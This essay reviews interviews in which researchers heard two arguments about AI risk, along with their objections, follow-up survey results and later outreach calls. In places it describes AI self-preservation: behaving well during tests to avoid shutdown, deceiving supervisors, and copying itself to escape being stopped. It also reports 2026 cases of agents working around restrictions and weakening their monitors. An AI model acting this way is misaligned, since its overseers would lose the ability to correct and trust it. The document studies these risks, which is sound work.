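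The tag for this case covered such varied answers that it is hard to know how many interviewees had it in mind. Some may have assumed that somebody else was handling the problem. The project team noticed that many researchers expected society, governments or the leading AI companies to have rules and safety measures in place, already or in time. That was optimistic in early 2022, because only a few hundred people worked directly on the problem.

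Gates found the objection confusing. Even if people kept getting better at aligning AI, Gates did not think this would necessarily lead to systems that shared all human values, given who was building them and what those builders wanted. Gates also doubted that companies had an economic reason to aim for that.

This reply works better for some kinds of failure than others. Customers will complain about an AI executive that ignores orders, but not about one that leaves awkward facts out of its memos if they never find out, so commercial pressure does much less to fix the second fault. People can also disagree about what counts as normal development. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* recommends research aimed at preventing catastrophes such as a permanent loss of human control, and describes finding concrete work to do today as a central challenge. If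 normal development includes this kind of research, the objector already agrees with Gates that somebody has to do it.

### Humans are misaligned too

Several interviewees compared misaligned AI to misaligned people, such as chief executives who care more about their bonuses than their customers, and rulers with far worse aims. Humanity has survived such people, which suggests that if a misaligned AI is no worse than they are, the damage it can do has a known limit. Laws, elections and competition also already help to reduce that damage.

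Gates gave three reasons for thinking AI would be different. Most people have little power, while a very general AI might have a lot. People also resemble each other because they share a biology and much of their culture, whereas designers could produce an AI with values unlike any human's. Finally, people have a chance to align these systems because they are the ones building them.

The chance to align AI is a good reason to do research on alignment, but it does not make AI more dangerous than people. The point about similarity is weaker for systems that learn from human writing. One sceptic Trötzmüller interviewed expected that "the AI will absorb some human morality from studying the world."

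Gates's point about power is much stronger. Bad rulers eventually die, and they depend on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers who may refuse to cooperate. A system that could copy itself and do all of those jobs would face neither limit, so we could not judge the worst it could do by the worst that humans have done. But this only answers people who think AI could become that powerful. Interviewees who doubt it disagree with Gates about capabilities, and comparing AI with humans will not resolve that disagreement.

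The computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* saw abusive companies and governments as a reason to agree with Gates. The neuroscientist thought an AI chief executive would have to either be a person or have complete control over people to give them what they want.

### Close enough

Several researchers told Gates to stop worrying because alignment doesn't need to be perfect. This is a good objection to the sentence Gates asked them to judge, which included the word "exactly". Most useful things don't do exactly what their designers intended, and a human executive who cares slightly too much about quarterly results can still run a decent company.

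Gates needs to explain why a small error would not stay small. One possible reason is that a gap in the objective does more harm as the system becomes more capable. A missing line about labour contracts does little harm when the AI executive can only think of ordinary contracts, but more once it can invent new ones. Another reason, which Gates relied on in the talk, is that a system may resist correction and so make even a modest error permanent.

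Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows that every imperfection ends in disaster. People could live with some permanent errors. The argument needs an estimate of how close to perfect is close enough, and Gates did not offer one. Of all the objections, this is the strongest against the argument as Gates worded it, but it is much weaker against a version in which designers leave out something large.

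### Testing first

Interviewees also expected developers to test an AI before relying on it. An AI chief executive would presumably make small decisions under supervision for months before it ran a company. Testers would notice a failure like the circling boat almost immediately and add safeguards before the system did anything important.

Gates answered this with the instrumental incentives argument. Developers will change or shut off a system that does badly in tests, and either would stop it from reaching its goal. A system that understands this has a reason to behave well during testing, whatever it would do afterwards. A good result might then show only that the system can tell what the testers want to see.

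This reasoning is sound, but it assumes a very capable system, with a goal that extends beyond the test, some way of telling that people are testing it, and the ability to plan around them. No system in 2022 behaved like this. An interviewee could therefore accept that tests would fail on such a system and still expect them to work on anything companies were likely to build soon.

That expectation looks weaker in late 2026. Laboratories test their models much more than they did in 2022, and the tests catch many problems. But in 2026 laboratories reported that agents they were evaluating or using internally had taken unintended actions on real outside systems, often by working around a restriction. The harm was mostly minor, but the developers had not caught the behaviour beforehand.

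### Writing a better objective

Many interviewees did not believe that anyone would give an AI the objectives in Gates's examples. They raised this objection to both arguments, and it was one of the two most common reasons for rejecting the instrumental incentives argument. The neuroscientist, for example, wanted the AI executive to maximise happiness instead of profit.

But recognising a bad objective is easier than writing a good one. A system that maximises happiness needs some way to measure it, and it might raise the measurement more easily by drugging people than by improving their lives. The neuroscientist was aware of this kind of problem, and a moment later compared the AI executive to Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which three simple laws have consequences nobody wanted.

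A more promising approach than writing down a complete objective is to build systems that are uncertain about their own goals and so have a reason to ask people what they want. Gates described research on such systems when someone at the talk asked how AI could follow human values that differ between cultures. These systems might also be easier to switch off, because they could treat an attempt to do so as a sign that they had misunderstood. Gates thought this research was still at a basic level. It also leaves open whose answers a system should follow when people disagree.

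Since 2022 developers have moved some way towards what these interviewees expected. They train language models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, so they do not need a formula for good behaviour. GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours to cure cancer suggests that a system can learn a lot that nobody wrote down. However, this kind of training rewards whatever people approve of, and people can approve of an incomplete memo. The objection has held up fairly well against the claim that developers must write human values down as mathematics, but less well against the wider worry that a system will learn the wrong thing.

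### Leaving out the wish to survive

The simplest version of this objection to the instrumental incentives argument was that designers would not give an AI any wish to survive. Gates answered that the argument does not require one. Some researchers suggested not telling the AI that people could shut it down, but Gates thought that any system able to find its way around the real world would work out that machines can be switched off.

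One of the sceptics Trötzmüller interviewed argued that even if staying switched on helps a system reach its goal, the system still has to learn that it helps. Machine learning systems learn from data or simulated practice. If designers discard the practice runs in which the system gets switched off, instead of scoring them as failures, training never teaches the system that being switched off is bad. For it to learn this, the sceptic said, "you'd have to really screw up the training."

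Gates's answer does not address this version, because it assumes that the system reasons from its goals to how to reach them. A system that plans in a general way could realise that a shutdown would end its project even if it had never practised avoiding one, just as people avoid cliffs without ever having fallen off one, but a system that only repeats what its training rewarded would not. Nobody in 2022 could be sure which description would fit advanced AI.

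The risk of misalignment probably depends heavily on the kind of training. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* revisits estimates its author made two years earlier. The author had put the chance that simply scaling up pre-trained models would cause catastrophic misalignment at 5–10%. (Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of existing data.) The estimate for the risk from extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world was 20–25%. The author's main concern was whether those tasks are long enough to reward a system for acquiring resources and power.

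Running a company is long, open-ended work in which staying in control helps. So an interviewee who expects designers to avoid the wrong loss function is also predicting that companies will not train AI on such work. But the work is worth a lot of money, which gives companies a strong reason to train AI on it.

### People and other AIs keeping watch

The other common reason for rejecting the instrumental incentives argument was that interviewees expected people to supervise AI systems, or one AI to check another. A sceptic in Trötzmüller's interviews could not see why anyone would let an AI both propose a solution and carry it out. The sceptic thought a person would study the proposal first, and perhaps use a completely different machine to act on it. When Trötzmüller asked whether the AI might bribe its operator, an interviewee answered that "there would always be multiple operators and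 oversight."

Gates considered some form of oversight essential, but thought that having a person check an AI's decisions would not be enough, because the AI might reason better than its supervisor and deceive them. Some researchers said that people could always stop an AI physically. Gates replied that a system as intelligent as a human might expect this and prepare for it, for instance by copying itself onto the internet.

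Oversight had already failed in Gates's example, since people read every plan before approving it and the memo was still incomplete. Extra readers would help only if they could discover what the memo left out. A second AI might be better at that, as it could read everything the first one read. But its developers would have to align it too, or at least ensure it had no reason to cover for the first. Oversight by AI therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. Still, Gates's reply shows only that oversight can fail, and a company that separates planning from action, as the sceptic proposed, would be considerably safer than one that does not.

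By late 2026 few companies were that careful. Companies routinely had AI agents plan and carry out long software tasks, and people reviewed the results afterwards. AI systems also monitored other AI systems, as some interviewees had predicted, and caught some bad behaviour. But laboratories reported cases of agents weakening the monitoring meant to cover them. Oversight has proved useful, but the people who run it do not treat it as sufficient.

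### AGI will never come

Twenty-one interviewees held throughout that AGI would never happen, so in their view both of Gates's arguments were about something that would never exist. Nine others said "never" at one point but also gave a date. Four of them put AGI more than 200 years away, three put it 50 to 200 years away, and two put it within 50 years.

The most common reason for saying "never" was doubt about current progress. Others thought intelligence needed a body, or that people would have to understand the brain first. Some believed creativity was unique to humans, or found it strange to imagine people making something smarter than themselves. A few expected AGI to be possible but thought people would see the danger and stop. Gates doubted that people are good at stopping something with huge amounts of money and power behind it.

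Gates replied to claims about human uniqueness by saying that evolution had already produced human intelligence. This is a strong argument against the view that human-level AI will never arrive, but a weak one against the view that it won't arrive for a long time, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* argued against expecting AGI from the methods of 2022, without calling it impossible. AI was improving exponentially, the neuroscientist said, but "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential," so a curve that later levels off can look the same at first. Existing tools failed in obvious ways outside the tasks they were built for. Tiny changes to a picture could make an image-recognition network give a bizarre answer, which suggested that such networks were not doing what people thought. Because companies and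 conferences rewarded beating the competition, few researchers tried to understand why their systems worked, and the neuroscientist expected them to be stuck once progress stalled.

One of Trötzmüller's interviewees argued that general intelligence needs some unknown ingredient that statistical learning lacks, so better language models were not evidence of progress: "If anything we are no closer to the thing that's missing." Gates answered doubts about current methods by pointing to the models released in April and May 2022. Those models were reasonable evidence that scaling still worked, but they could not persuade someone who thought scaling was improving the wrong thing. No result can count against the missing-ingredient argument unless its supporters say in advance what a system without the ingredient will be unable to do.

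Another of Trötzmüller's interviewees thought that a computer would never give a sensible answer to a complex question, such as when AGI will arrive, except by repeating an expert. This was plainly wrong by late 2026, when larger and differently trained deep learning systems answered such questions routinely, completed software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, and solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. AI had not replaced all human jobs, so AGI in Gates's loose sense had not arrived, and researchers who put it 50 or more years away may still be right. But those who expected deep learning to stop improving soon after GPT-3 were mistaken, and the most common reason for saying AGI would never arrive is now much weaker.

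A more modest objection was that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer to being built. Seven people said they would need to know what type of AGI was coming before they could work on making it safe. Gates was "quite sympathetic" to this, since someone worrying about alignment in the 1950s could hardly have made much progress without knowing about deep learning. Gates agreed that waiting would make sense if AGI were 300 years away, but replied that it might be only 10, 20 or 40. In 2022 the objection was reasonable only for people who expected AGI to be far off, and researchers in 2026 have far more capable systems to study.

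### Misuse and other dangers

Seventeen people told Gates that misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 said that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. These figures are minimums because Gates did not ask everyone to rank the risks, and only 29 people have any recorded answer in the group of tags that includes both views.

The argument for putting misuse first is that it is already happening. The neuroscientist pointed to many examples of "softer forms of AI being used for horrible things currently." People can worry about surveillance or automated weapons without accepting a theory about future systems. Solving the alignment problem might even make misuse worse, since an AI that did exactly what it was told would be more useful to a dictator.

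A researcher can think that misaligned AI is dangerous and that misused AI is more dangerous, so none of this shows that either of Gates's arguments is wrong. The project team sensibly advised people who talk to researchers to separate the two problems clearly, but that advice does not tell anyone which to work on first. Gates argued that risks from advanced AI received much less investment than present-day risks. That is a good reason for some people to start working on risks from advanced AI, even if misuse is the larger problem overall.

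People who thought other risks were worse often had a particular one in mind. They brought up nuclear war, and Gates believed the invasion of Ukraine had influenced them. When asked what might cause society to collapse in the next 50 years, the neuroscientist considered climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war much more likely than AI.

The usual reply is that the stakes are high. Gates asked people to consider even a small probability of extinction, because it would also prevent all future generations from living. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly wrote in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that extinction would be catastrophic enough to deserve special attention, if only to make sure that its probability is infinitesimal. He added that severe threats to democracy and human rights also deserve much more attention than they get.

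This may persuade people who think the probability is low but real, but not those who think it is close to zero. They can fairly object that the same reasoning would justify attention to almost any imagined catastrophe. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees called the case for AI risk a Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands money by promising or threatening something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. To answer that objection, a defender has to return to the two arguments and show that the probability is not tiny.

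### Films, paperclips and present-day failures

Gates found that researchers very often complained about the public's view of AI, having heard many fears based on films. Some told Gates that "this is not a Terminator situation." Gates agreed with them. The AI in Gates's arguments is indifferent to people and does not hate them. But an interviewee who has spent years telling relatives that robots will not rise up may hear the word "extinction" and assume that Gates is raising the same fear.

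Consciousness caused a similar misunderstanding. Some interviewees rejected the instrumental incentives argument because AI would not become conscious, which Gates was not claiming.

The best-known example of AI risk, an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them, can also lead people to reject the arguments. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees called it "entirely within the realm of sci-fi," because nobody could explain scientifically how a machine would convert matter in that way. Another complained that they heard about AI risk only through analogies such as paperclips, while climate scientists could explain the mechanisms they worried about. Gates's script instead used an AI chief executive, which is less vivid but involves contracts and memos, so listeners can picture every step. All of Gates's interviewees heard the executive example, so the interviews can't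 show which of the two is more persuasive.

Familiar technical problems were a better starting point. According to Gates, many researchers agreed with the alignment problem argument partly because they saw the same sort of failure in existing systems. The neuroscientist reached the conclusion independently through a familiar example, the altered pictures that fool image-recognition networks, and kept returning to it to explain how a system with a poorly controlled objective could go wrong on a larger scale. When Gates pointed out that a system planning against its operators is a somewhat different problem, the neuroscientist replied that the pictures only illustrated how easily things go wrong already, and that it would be much worse with general AI.

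It also helped when the interviewee could teach the interviewer something. The neuroscientist believed general intelligence might need chips whose circuits imitate neurons. Gates had not heard of the idea and asked several questions about how the chips worked before returning to the doubts about AGI. A short survey would have recorded only the answer "more than 50 years".

In the project team's experience, people who had never thought about AGI were more likely to revise their estimates during the interview. Those who firmly believed it would never come usually had a different view of the world, which one conversation was unlikely to change. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates suggested that people with established careers have more settled ideas and need more dialogue to change them. Gates also wrote in the comments that the conference authors' arguments were generally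 less carefully thought through than those of the five experts. Many of the objections were first reactions to an unfamiliar subject, and with a week's thought the interviewees might have dropped some and strengthened others.

### Sceptics who had already heard the case

About 90% of Trötzmüller's 22 interviewees had already spent at least ten hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety, and 40% had spent at least 100. They knew less about the technology than Gates's interviewees did, as 55% did not work with AI or machine learning. Trötzmüller recruited them through Reddit, Facebook and Slack, with an invitation aimed at people who thought the concerns were overblown. He wanted to collect as many different arguments as possible and did not count how often each came up, so his interviews do not show which objections are common.

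His interviewees raised many of the same objections. They thought that current methods lacked something, that people would supervise AI as a tool, that developers could easily set safe limits, and that other dangers were more urgent. They knew a lot about the debate and little about the technology, so these objections are not limited to people who have just heard the arguments or to machine learning experts. The overlap is less useful as evidence that the objections are right, since the interviewees could easily have picked them up from each other.

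These interviewees spent more time than Gates's on what a superintelligent system could do. Several doubted that intelligence alone would give a machine much influence. They said that the world is too chaotic to predict, that an AI would need physical resources and human helpers, and that people would notice if it began to acquire them. One argued that a single AI could not defeat a civilisation of millions of cooperating people. Gates's two statements covered what a system would want and whether that was dangerous, but left out most of the steps between wanting power and getting it. Anyone making a more thorough case would have to defend those steps too.

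Distrust of the AI safety community was the biggest difference between Trötzmüller's interviews and Gates's. Some of Trötzmüller's interviewees thought the community relied too heavily on a few thinkers, such as Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and one said it looked like a cult. Others suspected researchers of exaggerating the importance of their own work, or objected to spending money on speculative projects when it could have saved children's lives. Most of Gates's interviewees had never heard of AI alignment, so they had little reason to hold opinions about the people who worked on it. The invitations also differed, since Trötzmüller asked people whether AI safety got too much attention and Gates's email did not mention the subject.

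The studies can hardly be compared on misuse, because Trötzmüller's question about extinction excluded cases where bad actors use AI as a tool. His list of arguments also omits the claim that humans are misaligned too. It does include the claim that alignment is impossible because human goals constantly conflict. Interviewees who said this were sceptical of safety work for nearly the opposite reason to those who thought alignment was easy.

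Trötzmüller began the interviews believing that AGI posed a substantial existential risk this century. He found only a few of the objections convincing and did not meaningfully change his position. Some sceptics were more open to changing their views, at least in principle. One did not expect AGI in the next 50 years and wanted to spend less on AI safety than on preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics. When Trötzmüller asked what they would think if AGI were 20 years away, the interviewee said they would want to invest a lot of effort, even if it was unlikely to succeed.

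## Interest in alignment work, changed minds and later action

Towards the end of many interviews, Gates asked whether the researcher would work on alignment research. Fifty-five of the 97 interviewees have a recorded answer. Thirteen said they were interested but named something they would need first, three already did such research, 35 in effect said no, and four gave other answers. Those 13 are 24% of the people with a recorded answer and 13% of all interviewees. The true share of interested people among all 97 probably lies between those figures, because Gates tended to skip the question with sceptics.

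Gates asked the question in several ways. One version was what would motivate the person to work on the problem. In another, Gates asked them to imagine they were working on it in a year's time and explain how that came about, which makes it easier to express interest than a plain "would you?" Some people also misunderstood what kind of work Gates meant. At least five of the 35 said yes but were thinking of near-term safety, so the project team counted them as declining.

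### What researchers said they would need

*Interviews* reports that almost all of the 13 said they would have to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. This is reasonable, because the story of the AI chief executive may persuade a researcher that a problem exists without giving them anything specific to start on.

Gates suspected that many people thought they were being asked whether they had enough freedom to take on an alignment project close to their current research, which is a narrower question than the one in the script. Their answer would then depend on what they thought alignment was, and some took it to mean ethics. Gates concluded that people presenting the arguments should bring concrete problems related to the listener's current work. A researcher can take on one such project without abandoning their other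 work.

Many who declined said alignment was not their problem to address, because they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions. Others felt they were too far from the forefront of the relevant research to be a good fit. Someone can give either reason and still accept the arguments. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig*, for example, completely agreed with the alignment problem argument but preferred to pursue other interests.

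Some people wanted to see examples of alignment problems or instrumental incentives in current systems before they would be interested. In early 2022 Gates could cite the circling boat as an example of a misspecified objective, but conceded that no existing system schemed to avoid being shut off. Empirical researchers need something to measure, so the lack of examples was a practical obstacle as well as a reason for doubt. Newer systems could remove this obstacle by providing examples, even if the arguments persuaded no one.

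People who expected AGI later were less interested in alignment work. All 13 interested people, and the three who already worked on alignment, said at some point that AGI would happen. Interest had little to do with accepting the arguments. Among people who answered both questions, four of the 13 who never accepted the alignment problem argument were interested (31%), compared with nine of the 37 who accepted it (24%). The 37 include the three existing alignment researchers, and counting them as interested raises the second figure to 32%.

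Gates had expected willingness to work on alignment to measure sympathy with the arguments, but abandoned that idea. The measure failed partly because Gates asked only a few sceptics about such work, presumably the more open ones. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a researcher's choice of work as a sign of what they believe.

### Changed minds during the call

Gates also asked interviewees what they thought of the conversation and whether they had changed their mind "on anything" during it. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer to the second question, 24 said yes, 22 said no and 12 were ambiguous. The share who said yes is too high to represent all the interviewees, because Gates chose not to ask some of them.

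The wording is very broad, since "anything" could include when AGI will arrive or the existence of a research field the person had never heard of. Asking people how they found the interview also encourages them to compliment it.

Reporting a change of mind was almost unrelated to accepting the arguments or to interest in alignment research. Its correlation was 0.01 with accepting the alignment problem argument, 0.10 with accepting the instrumental incentives argument, and 0.04 with interest in alignment research. People who thought AGI would never happen seldom reported changing their minds, though that link was fairly weak (rho = 0.24, p = 0.07). So the 24 who reported a change were not simply the people who came to agree with Gates. Some who accepted an argument had probably agreed with it from the start, and others changed their minds about something else.

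The answer predicted what people told Gates months later. The published correlation (rho = 0.49, n = 50, p = 0.0004) implies that nearly four in five of those who had said yes reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. Seven of the 19 who had said no (37%) also reported a lasting effect, but only one of the seven or eight who had given ambiguous answers did.

Gates took this correlation as a reason to ask people at the end of a conversation whether they had changed their minds, because a yes "means something". It may mean that the change lasted, or that some people are more inclined than others to give a friendly interviewer good news and did so both times. The correlation can't separate these explanations because both answers are self-reports to the same interviewer.

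### The email of 29 July 2022

Between five and six months after the interviews, Gates emailed the 86 people from the university study to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. They could answer only yes or no. Eighty-two people (95%) replied, some after a reminder.

Forty-two of the 82 people who replied (51%) reported a lasting effect, and 12 (15%) reported a new action. If the 82 were a random sample of researchers who would agree to such an interview, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 41% to 62% for lasting effects and 9% to 24% for new actions. Four other people never replied. Including them would put lasting effects at 49% if all four had said no and 53% if all four had said yes.

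Gates was surprised by how many people replied and how many reported a lasting effect. The reply rate is a good sign that few interviewees resented the conversation, although a reply needed to be only three letters long.

### Lasting effects without agreement

The breakdown below combines the study's percentages to show how many of the people who reported a lasting effect had accepted the arguments. It counts the few missing answers as not accepting.

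| Accepted during the interview | People who replied | Lasting effect | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arguments | 30 | 14 (47%) | 5 (17%) |
| Only the alignment problem | 17 | 7 (41%) | 4 (24%) |
| Only instrumental incentives | 16 | 11 (69%) | 0 (0%) |
| Neither argument | 19 | 10 (53%) | 3 (16%) |
| Total | 82 | 42 (51%) | 12 (15%) |

People who accepted neither argument reported lasting effects about as often as people who accepted both. Those who accepted the alignment problem argument, with or without the other one, reported lasting effects less often than everyone else (21 of 47, or 45%, compared with 21 of 35, or 60%). But they reported new actions more often (nine of 47, or 19%, compared with three of 35, or 9%).

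The project team suggested that even unconvinced people had found the discussion intellectually interesting. Prior agreement could also matter, since people who accept an argument because they have long thought something similar have little to revise. Someone who spends 20 minutes arguing against an unfamiliar idea may keep thinking about it. But people have little reason to change their work to address a problem they don't believe exists.

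These explanations are plausible, but the gap in lasting effects may be due to chance. If acceptance made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 17% of the time. The evidence for a link with new actions is only slightly stronger (p = 0.10). The pattern also reverses for the other argument, instrumental incentives. People who accepted it reported lasting effects a little more often than the rest (54% against 47%) and new actions less often (11% against 19%).

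Most of the odd pattern comes from the 16 people who accepted only the instrumental incentives argument. They reported the most lasting effects and no new actions. Without them, the gaps for the alignment problem argument shrink to 45% against 53% for lasting effects, and 19% against 16% for new actions. Such a small group with an unusual combination of views is a poor basis for a theory of persuasion. Gates looked for a way to predict either outcome from people's reactions to the arguments and concluded there wasn't one.

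### The 12 people who acted

None of the 13 people who had expressed interest in alignment research reported a new action. Of the 12 people who did report one, seven had declined to work on alignment and five had no recorded answer about whether they would.

Eleven of the 13 interested people replied to the email. Among those who had declined, seven of 28 (25%) reported a new action. If each of the 11 had also had a 25% chance of acting, the probability that none would act would be about 4% (0.75^11). Using the rate for all 82 people (12 of 82, or just under 15%), the probability would be about 18%.

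Neither figure is strong evidence that interested people were less likely to act. The 25% comes from only 28 people, and the true rate among people who declined could be from about 13% to 43%. The team also noticed the zero while looking through dozens of comparisons, and a few results at the 4% level would be expected by chance among that many. The result is stronger evidence against interested people having been more likely to act. If interest had been a real intention, so that 40% of the interested people went on to act, the chance of seeing no action among 11 would be about 0.4%.

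Perhaps nobody met the conditions the 13 had named. If a researcher had said "I would need a specific question" and still had none in July, not acting was consistent with that answer. Others may have expressed interest because it was easier than turning Gates down. Gates had doubted that the people in this group would act and was unsure how to interpret their answers.

A researcher who declined to do alignment research could still have reported a new action at work, such as talking to a colleague about the risks or testing a model more carefully. Some of the people who had told Gates that AGI would never happen also reported new actions.

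Nearly all of the twelve people who reported a new action had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. The published correlation (rho = –0.24, p = 0.03) implies that one of the 31 people who had heard of it took a new action, compared with ten of the 50 who had not. The twelfth person has no recorded answer on whether they had heard of it. People new to the subject had more to learn from the interview, while those who already knew about it had already had the chance to act. None of the existing alignment researchers reported doing anything new because of the interview, as would be expected. But beginners could also more easily report a new action, since they might count reading their first paper on the subject.

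Only 12 people reported a new action, so correlations with it need careful interpretation. Another, even stronger correlation implies that four of the seven respondents in computational neuroscience or biology reported a new action, compared with eight of the other 75 (p = 0.0007). There is no obvious reason why an argument about AI chief executives should move neuroscientists in particular. The result is also not statistically significant after the strict correction for the number of correlations Shermohammed calculated.

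### Why 51% is not the share converted

A researcher who left the interview more worried about AI would answer yes to the email's question, and so would one who had worked out for the first time why the worry was mistaken. The 51% therefore doesn't measure how many of these researchers Gates persuaded that AI is dangerous.

Of the 42 people who reported a lasting effect, 28 had not accepted both arguments in the interview, and ten of those 28 had accepted neither. Only 14 of the 82 (17%) both accepted the two arguments and reported a lasting effect. Even this 17% is not the share of people the interviews persuaded, because some of the 14 may have accepted the arguments before they met Gates, and some of the other 68 may have accepted them afterwards.

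The answers also don't measure how large the changes were. Someone who now pays a little more attention to AI news would answer yes, and so would someone who has started to fear human extinction. Gates acknowledged that it was hard to know what the lasting effects or new actions were, but thought the comments some people added about their beliefs showed that the question meant something to many of them. People who explained why they had answered no about new actions mentioned things like projects and decision-making. They seem to have set a fairly high standard for what counted as an action, which makes the 15% a little more impressive if the people who said yes used the same standard.

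Demand effects probably raised both figures. Interviewees were replying to the person who had paid them and talked with them for up to an hour, and many must have guessed which answer Gates hoped for. They could easily say that their beliefs had changed, and nobody could check. It is harder to say that your actions have changed without having something in mind, so the 15% is probably less inflated than the 51%. Politeness clearly didn't sway everyone, since 40 people told Gates that the interview had had no lasting effect on their beliefs.

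Gates also had no comparison group. Google and DeepMind published PaLM and Gato between the interviews and the email, and researchers who never spoke to Gates may also have revised their views that spring. People answering the email had to judge for themselves whether the interview had caused any change, which is difficult months later. According to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates sent resources to interviewees after at least the 11 separate interviews, so some may also have been thinking of material they read afterwards.

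In a better test, Gates would have interviewed some researchers about AI in general, without the two arguments, and sent them the same email. Gates could also have asked everyone the same questions about AI risk before the interview and in July, to measure how far their views moved and in which direction. Gates did neither, so the follow-up is decent evidence that many researchers found the conversation memorable, but much weaker evidence that it changed their beliefs about AI risk.

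### Arkose's calls with researchers

Gates continued this kind of conversation at Arkose, whose calls with 311 machine learning professionals were for recruitment rather than research. The calls averaged 37 minutes, and 96% of the professionals had only one. According to Arkose, callers introduced catastrophic risks from AI, then discussed jobs, funding, training and research directions in the person's own area. In effect, the calls offered what interested researchers in the 2022 interviews had said they lacked.

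In a 2025 exchange with a reader of its funding appeal, Arkose said that academics often needed to hear that AI safety was a legitimate field, with papers at leading conferences and research funding. Its callers told professors about open funds and looked for overlap between safety research and the professors' own work. This approach is very different from asking researchers what they think of an AI that avoids being shut off.

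The people on these calls were also more likely to be interested than Gates's interviewees. Arkose chose whom to email partly by how likely they were to care about or benefit from a call, and only 2.3% of those emailed responded. These emails, sent to conference authors, led to 62% of the calls Arkose had held by early 2025. Arkose judged that 46% of the people on those calls had no prior knowledge of AI safety and that another 25% had at most heard vague arguments. Most of the other calls were with people who already knew more about AI safety, including referrals from safety programmes, so complete newcomers from the email campaign accounted for less than 30% of all calls.

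Among people who gave feedback, the share who said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety stayed between 77% and 79% as the number of calls rose from 161 to 311. About half of the people called gave feedback. If the calls accelerated nobody else's involvement, the final share would fall from 78% to about 41% of everyone called.

"Accelerated" covers some very small changes. After 161 calls, Arkose published a breakdown of 86 answers:

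| Expected change in involvement | Share of the 86 |
|---|---|
| Faster by up to 3 months | 61.6% |
| Faster by 3 to 12 months | 13.9% |
| Significant change of trajectory | 3.5% |
| None of these | about 21% |

Arkose asked people how much they thought the call would change their involvement, so their answers are forecasts, more like the interest that 13 researchers expressed to Gates than the new actions that 12 reported later. Most of those who expected any change thought they would do something at most three months sooner than they would have anyway. Arkose considered a speed-up of one to three months a great outcome for a professor, who may lead a whole group of students. Only three of the 86 expected a significant change of trajectory.

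Arkose also sent people a form six months after their call. In a funding application written after 223 calls, Arkose reported 12 responses. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Gates's email left out concrete outcomes like these. The 12 were probably not a random sample, since people with something to report have more reason to fill in a form. Even if they were, five out of 12 would be compatible with anywhere from about 19% to 68% of people applying for new jobs because of the call. Five out of 223, or 2%, would be too low an estimate, because some of the calls were less than six months old and many people who received the form may not have answered it.

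Arkose introduced some people to AI safety experts, and 14 of them gave feedback six weeks later. Nine had spoken to the expert, and all nine called the connection valuable or extremely valuable. This is another small piece of evidence about behaviour, since speaking to an expert takes more effort than ticking a box at the end of a call.

The application also gives a rough idea of how much Gates's personal manner mattered. Victoria Brook took over the calls in mid-2024, and 76% of the 38 people who gave feedback on Brook's calls said their involvement had accelerated, compared with 79% for Gates's calls. So the enthusiasm did not depend on Gates alone, although both callers worked for the same cause and 38 people are too few to rule out a sizeable difference between them.

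When a commenter asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes and published research, Arkose cited privacy as a reason for not sharing specific successes and posted a chart of answers to the six-month form. Arkose had no comparison group either. Changing direction mid-career is difficult, and Arkose admitted in its application that getting senior researchers to do so after a single call might be "just too hard". After 161 calls, three people had reported a significant change of trajectory, and the total was still three after 223 calls.

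## Which readings and pitches researchers liked and disliked

Gates told nearly all the interviewees the same story about an AI chief executive, so we can't tell from the 2022 interviews whether they would have responded better to another way of presenting the risk. Two accounts from later that year give some idea. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) described what he learned as a doctoral student in Tübingen from raising the subject with 100 to 200 academics. Two months later, in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) reported a pilot study in which machine learning researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety.

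### The eight texts

Gates and Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, picked people at random from those who had papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR (another leading machine learning conference) in 2021. Between 28 and 30 people rated each text from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The same people read everything in the same order, as part of a larger paid survey. The suggested times total three and a half hours, and researchers willing to spend that long were probably more patient with the subject than most.

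They started with two short pieces by established AI researchers. Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014) takes its title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as moonshine shortly before another physicist thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell makes both arguments that Gates later put to interviewees. Sam Bowman's *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* (2022) addresses his colleagues in natural language processing, the field behind GPT-3.

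Jacob Steinhardt's blog series *More Is Different for AI* (2022) came next. Participants read the first four posts. Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, argues that AI systems acquire new kinds of behaviour as they grow, so researchers should use thought experiments as well as extrapolating from present systems. He discusses danger mostly in the fourth post.

Participants then watched or read a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2021). The talk condenses a report that, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, sets out and evaluates an argument that misaligned, power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2070. Carlsmith gives each premise a rough probability. Ajeya Cotra's *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) explains how training could produce a dangerous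 model. Cotra imagines a child who inherits a company and has to hire someone to run it, but can't easily tell an honest candidate from a flatterer or a schemer.

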